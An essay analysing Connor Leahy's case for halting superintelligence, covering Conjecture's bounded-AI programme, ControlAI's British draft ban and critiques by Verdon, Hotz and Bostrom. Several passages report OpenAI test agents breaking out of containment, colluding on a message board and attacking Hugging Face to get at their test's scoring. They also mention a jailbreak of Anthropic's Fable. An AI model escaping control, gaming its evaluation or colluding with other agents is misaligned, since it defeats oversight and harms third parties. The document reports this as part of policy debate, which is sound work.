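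Researchers trying to understand the internals of existing models have also had trouble. In a December 2026 update on its priorities, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. This supports Leahy and Alfour's pessimism, although "difficult" is weaker than "hopeless".

Even partial understanding could be useful, for instance by helping people notice that a model was planning something harmful. But bounded AI requires more, because its maker has to know that the system cannot carry out certain plans at all, including ones nobody has thought to look for. Conjecture was right that this requires a different way of building AI, but it did not show that its own approach would work.

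### What became of the programme

Leahy and Alfour say least about the fifth phase, cognitive emulation. They observe that mathematicians pass on many of their tricks by word of mouth, and would like to turn such know-how into programs that others can reuse. They also imagine an interactive teacher that improves as it works with students, while its builders come to understand the subject better. They leave the questions of what human cognition is and how to achieve it in a machine for "another day".

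In 2023, bounded systems were meant to help researchers align stronger AI. The later roadmap presents them mainly as a source of economic benefits that existing institutions can absorb, and Leahy told a reader that the programme was about staying below AGI and superintelligence, not building them. The newer purpose suits Leahy's hopes for the future better, since a society could live with bounded AI for as long as it liked.

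The roadmap appeared on LessWrong as *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, and one reader there thought Conjecture had "lost the plot" by complaining about AI art and coding assistants when AI might kill everyone. Leahy answered that complexity was the common cause of both problems, and that if people had simple designs for superintelligence that they fully understood, the technical side of the extinction risk would be practically solved. That is probably true, but it depends on such designs existing.

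Another reader asked how readable software would deal with standard alignment problems, such as whether a system keeps its goals as it changes. Leahy's main reply was that builders could choose not to build a system whose behaviour they could not guarantee. The reader objected that developers often give up readability to gain capability. Leahy agreed this was possible and called it a problem for governance, so the technical plan works only if someone makes developers follow it.

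Conjecture's public results were modest. People could use Tactics and try CTAC, but the roadmap reports no trial in which either made an AI system safer or more reliable than an ordinary one. Days after publishing the roadmap, Conjecture posted two tutorials, one for a simple text game and one for a copy of Infinite Craft, a game about combining words. In April 2025 these were still the latest articles listed on its website.

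Conjecture does not appear to have published an empty language model or a working cognitive emulation before it wound down in 2026, and Leahy did not take the programme to another laboratory. He attributes this to a lack of money, which is plausible because the most original part of the plan was too expensive to try. If he is right, the idea went untested because Conjecture could not find backers for it.

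## Why Leahy wants superintelligence halted first

Conjecture's failure to find money for bounded AI fits a view that Leahy now presses in Washington, that careful developers cannot keep up with careless ones unless the law holds the careless ones back. Leahy has made the case for a ban in pieces, over several years. Put together, it runs like this:

1. People can get most of what they want from AI without superintelligence.
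2. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, or how to tell in advance which system will turn out to be one.
3. If someone builds one that people cannot control, nobody will be able to undo the mistake.
4. Companies that build only what they understand will fall behind companies that do not.

Leahy therefore concludes that governments have to stop superintelligence first, and then society can take its time with bounded AI. He also assumes that governments can enforce a halt and that it would do more good than harm. Much of the criticism concerns these two assumptions.

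### Driving in fog

On Modern CTO, Leahy compared AI development to driving in thick fog with a cliff somewhere ahead. The driver can crawl along slowly enough never to go over, or pull over and work out where the road is, and Leahy would pull over. The fog stands for how little anyone understands intelligence. Claude, Anthropic's model, has read more than Leahy ever will and is better at mathematics, but it fails at things he finds easy, and Leahy says no theory explains how to compare the two. If nobody can measure how intelligent today's systems are, no company can promise that its next one won't be superintelligent.

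Not knowing where the cliff is makes it hard to be confident that it is near or far, and a driver who cannot reverse a fall has good reason to be careful. But Leahy also allows for crawling, and a laboratory that tests each model before releasing it could say that it is already crawling. Leahy answers that the companies are racing and do not know how to make their products safe. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model temporarily. Leahy says the reason was a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to do what its makers have forbidden. Technologists objected in an open letter that all models have jailbreaks and nobody knows how to get rid of them, which Leahy considered an excellent reason to take the product off the market.

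A more alarming example came that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Leahy, whose account Ashby (2026) summarises in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, the AI wanted to steal the answers to its test. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the attack in August, thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. On either account, OpenAI failed to contain systems far weaker than a superintelligence. The attack was not catastrophic, and investigators could still reconstruct what had happened.

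Leahy thinks that once superintelligence exists, it would soon be too late to act. Anyone who had the software could copy it, so there would quickly be millions or billions of superintelligences, each better than people at making weapons, trading shares and winning political campaigns. These abilities would lead to extinction only if the systems also had goals that people do not share. The failures of control at OpenAI make that more plausible, but they do not show how likely it is.

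Leahy says none of this applies to AI in general. The comparison of AlphaFold to electricity and superintelligence to nuclear weapons works well for AlphaFold, which can help a drug company but cannot hack a bank. The aircraft and reactors that Leahy and Alfour praised in 2024 support the same argument, since both industries learned to manage their dangers while keeping their benefits.

Leahy's proposed halt is also conditional. If the best mathematicians, scientists and philosophers spent three generations working on how to control superintelligence, Leahy would be "open to" building it, but even then says only "maybe". Leahy would loosen the rules on weaker systems sooner, as understanding improves over the coming years and decades.

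### From building first to banning first

In 2023, Leahy already wanted the companies to stop, but was running a company with a technical plan to have bounded systems working before anyone deployed an AGI. By the end of 2024, the halt came first in Leahy and Alfour's plan, which assumed that governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, describes how governments might halt superintelligence. Miotti founded ControlAI and previously worked on policy at Conjecture. The plan has three phases: safety, stability and flourishing. Governments would first ban superintelligence, along with AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment and AI whose limits its makers cannot establish. They would license other powerful systems, with the aim of keeping anyone from building superintelligence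 for twenty years. Countries would then create international institutions, including a shared laboratory, so that the ban survived rivalry between them. Researchers would develop a proper science of intelligence only in the last phase, and use it to build transformative AI under human control.

Leahy's move from Conjecture to ControlAI fits his view that superintelligence should be halted first, and it partly reflects a judgement about competition. A company can make a neural network more capable without understanding it, so one that stops to understand it pays for research its rivals skip. Conjecture's end is limited evidence for this, since investors may also have doubted that its method would work.

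### What the ban would forbid

On Modern CTO, Leahy said that ControlAI takes its definition of superintelligence from a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and described superintelligence as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. The bill they introduced in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines it differently, as AI that can work alone for long periods on broad goals, can match or exceed humans at most mental tasks, and may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. AI that could easily be modified to have all three traits also qualifies. The bill would require developers of very large models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing, but it would not ban superintelligence.

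Leahy's paraphrase is much closer to the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* that ControlAI drafted for Britain. That bill covers any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The senators' definition starts at roughly human level. Both definitions would apply long before a machine outdid all of humanity together, which is how Leahy defined superintelligence in 2025. Leahy accepts that the legal definition is broad, but argues that the law has to stop people well before the line because nobody knows where it is.

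Leahy said around 1 July 2026 that an American draft bill was "not ready for prime time" and would go on ControlAI's website within weeks or months. The British draft was already public. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped with the British draft, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament in September. In its description of its American work, ControlAI lists more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, but no bill of its own.

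The British draft shows in detail what Leahy's proposals could look like as law. Anyone who intentionally tries to develop superintelligence, or recklessly risks doing so, could go to prison for life. Leahy compares this to the law on nuclear bombs, under which a failed attempt is still a crime. A company could lose 10% of its worldwide turnover, and a court would order its models destroyed. The draft also rules out the defence that the work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind".

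Most of the draft concerns what it calls precursors. Large suppliers of computing power would keep a register of who uses it and for what. Developers would have to take precautions against making AI better at hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. The draft is stricter about automated AI research, making it a crime, with the same penalties, to let AI choose the designs or methods of AI research unless a person had approved them before each important stage. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Leahy says all the major AI companies are trying to automate their research like this, so the clause would affect them immediately. In the interview he sounded a little less strict, calling for regulation and for the National Security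 Agency to see what the companies were doing.

The draft sets no expiry date for the ban and no test that would end it. Parliament could repeal the law, like any other, after three generations of successful research, but the draft does not include Leahy's condition for lifting the ban.

A national ban would achieve little if another country went ahead. Leahy wants an arrangement in which the United States and China can each check that the other is not building superintelligence, and the British draft would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban with inspections. Leahy's claim that superintelligence is "an adversary", whoever builds it, is important to whether such a treaty would hold. States have a reason to want nuclear weapons because they can control them. If a superintelligence would destroy its own makers, no government gains by cheating, and a treaty should be easier to keep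 than one on nuclear arms. But governments would have to believe this, since one that thought it could control a superintelligence would still be tempted to build it.

ControlAI opposes moratoriums on data centres because they do not address the risk of extinction, and this position suits Leahy's wish to keep useful AI. But it would also make a halt on superintelligence harder to check, because the computers would remain in place and inspectors would have to find out what each country was running on them.

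The immediate obstacle to a ban is political. The British government was considering only narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*), and private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a separate bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Beasley suggested to Leahy that only a disaster on the scale of 9/11 would get a ban passed. Leahy replied that there had been plenty of warning shots, and that a crisis changes the law only when campaigners have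 spent years preparing for it.

### Who would hold the power

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, thinks such laws are themselves the danger. In a 2024 debate with Leahy on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Verdon argued that heavy regulation concentrates power in central institutions and holds back the growth a civilisation needs to adapt. Leahy pressed Verdon on whether society should ban any technology, using examples such as leaded petrol and freely available designs for the F-16 fighter jet.

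These examples show that some bans are sensible, but they don't answer Verdon's worry about power. Under ControlAI's British draft, the home secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the company had broken no law. Inspectors could test the company's systems and forbid it to keep a record of the tests. These are large powers to give a minister, although the minister would have to explain each renewal to Parliament. The draft does protect against one version of Verdon's fear, because its prohibitions also bind the government, so the state could not outlaw superintelligence for everyone else and then build its own.

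George Hotz, a programmer and entrepreneur who debated Leahy on the same podcast in 2023, wanted to spread the power out instead by having developers publish their systems, so that many AIs would compete and none could dominate. He doubted that anyone could truly align AI. Leahy answered that AIs that do not share human values could ignore or harm people no matter how many there are.

Competition among rulers has often protected ordinary people, but largely because the rulers needed them as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. Leahy made a related point on Modern CTO when explaining the ideas of Nick Land, a philosopher whose writing he otherwise calls vile. Land imagined an economy in which capital gradually replaces labour until it needs none. Rival AIs there could keep one another in check and still have no use for humans. They might also cooperate, since separate systems do not automatically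 act as rivals. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating on a message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents all came from one company, so they are a poor test of Hotz's idea, which depends on AIs with different owners and aims.

### Useful and dangerous in the same model

AlphaFold was a convenient example because it does one thing. A general model does many things, and its developer cannot easily choose which. Leahy is impressed by Claude's mathematics, and the company that makes Claude also makes Mythos. Leahy said on Modern CTO that, according to the director of the National Security Agency, Mythos could hack into most of the agency's classified systems in hours.

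Models like these support Leahy's claim that AI can be very useful without being superintelligent, but they make it harder to separate useful AI from dangerous AI. Finding a mathematical proof and finding a flaw in a bank's software both take long, careful reasoning, and a model that improves at one may well improve at the other. ControlAI's draft would address this by requiring developers to screen their training data, avoid rewarding dangerous skills, and watch for harmless abilities that carry over into dangerous ones. Nobody has shown that developers can do this reliably without making the model worse at science.

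The draft's wording adds to the difficulty. Its definition of dangerous technology includes "vehicles" and "robotic systems" capable of causing physical harm, so a model that could design a lorry on its own might qualify. A company that trained a model to break into its customers' networks, to find their weak points before criminals did, could be committing the offence that carries a life sentence. Ministers would have to show that their precautions restricted no more than the threat required, which might protect the developer of the lorry-designing model but would give the security company little reassurance.

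Leahy could reasonably reply that the draft mostly restricts improvements in dangerous skills, so people could go on using models like today's. The possible loss from the ban is whatever discoveries the next few generations of general models would have led to.

### The people who would die waiting

For a transhumanist, the benefits lost by halting superintelligence could include a cure for ageing. Nick Bostrom, who was once on the Extropians' email list, made this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually unless medicine changes radically. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison, since a person who declines to play goes on living.

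The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose the average person has forty years left, and a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy young adult. People would then live about 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were between building it now and never building it, building it now would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of catastrophe was below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

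That figure is less damaging to Leahy's case than it looks, because he proposes using the delay to make the technology safer, which can be worthwhile even on Bostrom's terms. A little under 1% of the world's population dies each year. In a simple version of the calculation, another year's delay is therefore worth it if research raises the chance of success by more than that proportion, for example from 50% to 50.5%. A twenty-year halt like the one in *A Narrow Path* would have to raise it from 50% to roughly 60%, which is a demanding but not absurd goal. On the same calculation, even a rise from 50% to certainty would not justify waiting three generations, because most people alive today would be dead by then.

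Bostrom also favours a pause in many versions of the model, but a brief one near the end. Developers would move quickly to AGI, then stop to study the real system before deploying it fully. This requires them to know when they are near the end, and Leahy says nobody knows that.

In *The Ideology Behind AI* (July 2026), Leahy told Robert Wright that superintelligence is a worse bet than Russian roulette. His other commitments suggest a fuller answer to Bostrom. A patient agrees to surgery, but the companies have not asked eight billion people whether they accept the risk of superintelligence. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born, and Leahy thinks the present generation owes them what its own ancestors gave it. A parent might well refuse a gamble that offered them another thousand years of life at a high risk to their children and future grandchildren.

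An eighty-year-old who wants to live could accept all of this and still die because of the delay. Leahy could offer that person only the hope that bounded AI will produce much better medicine in the meantime. AlphaFold makes some such progress believable, but Leahy has not shown that bounded AI could defeat ageing, or how long it would take.
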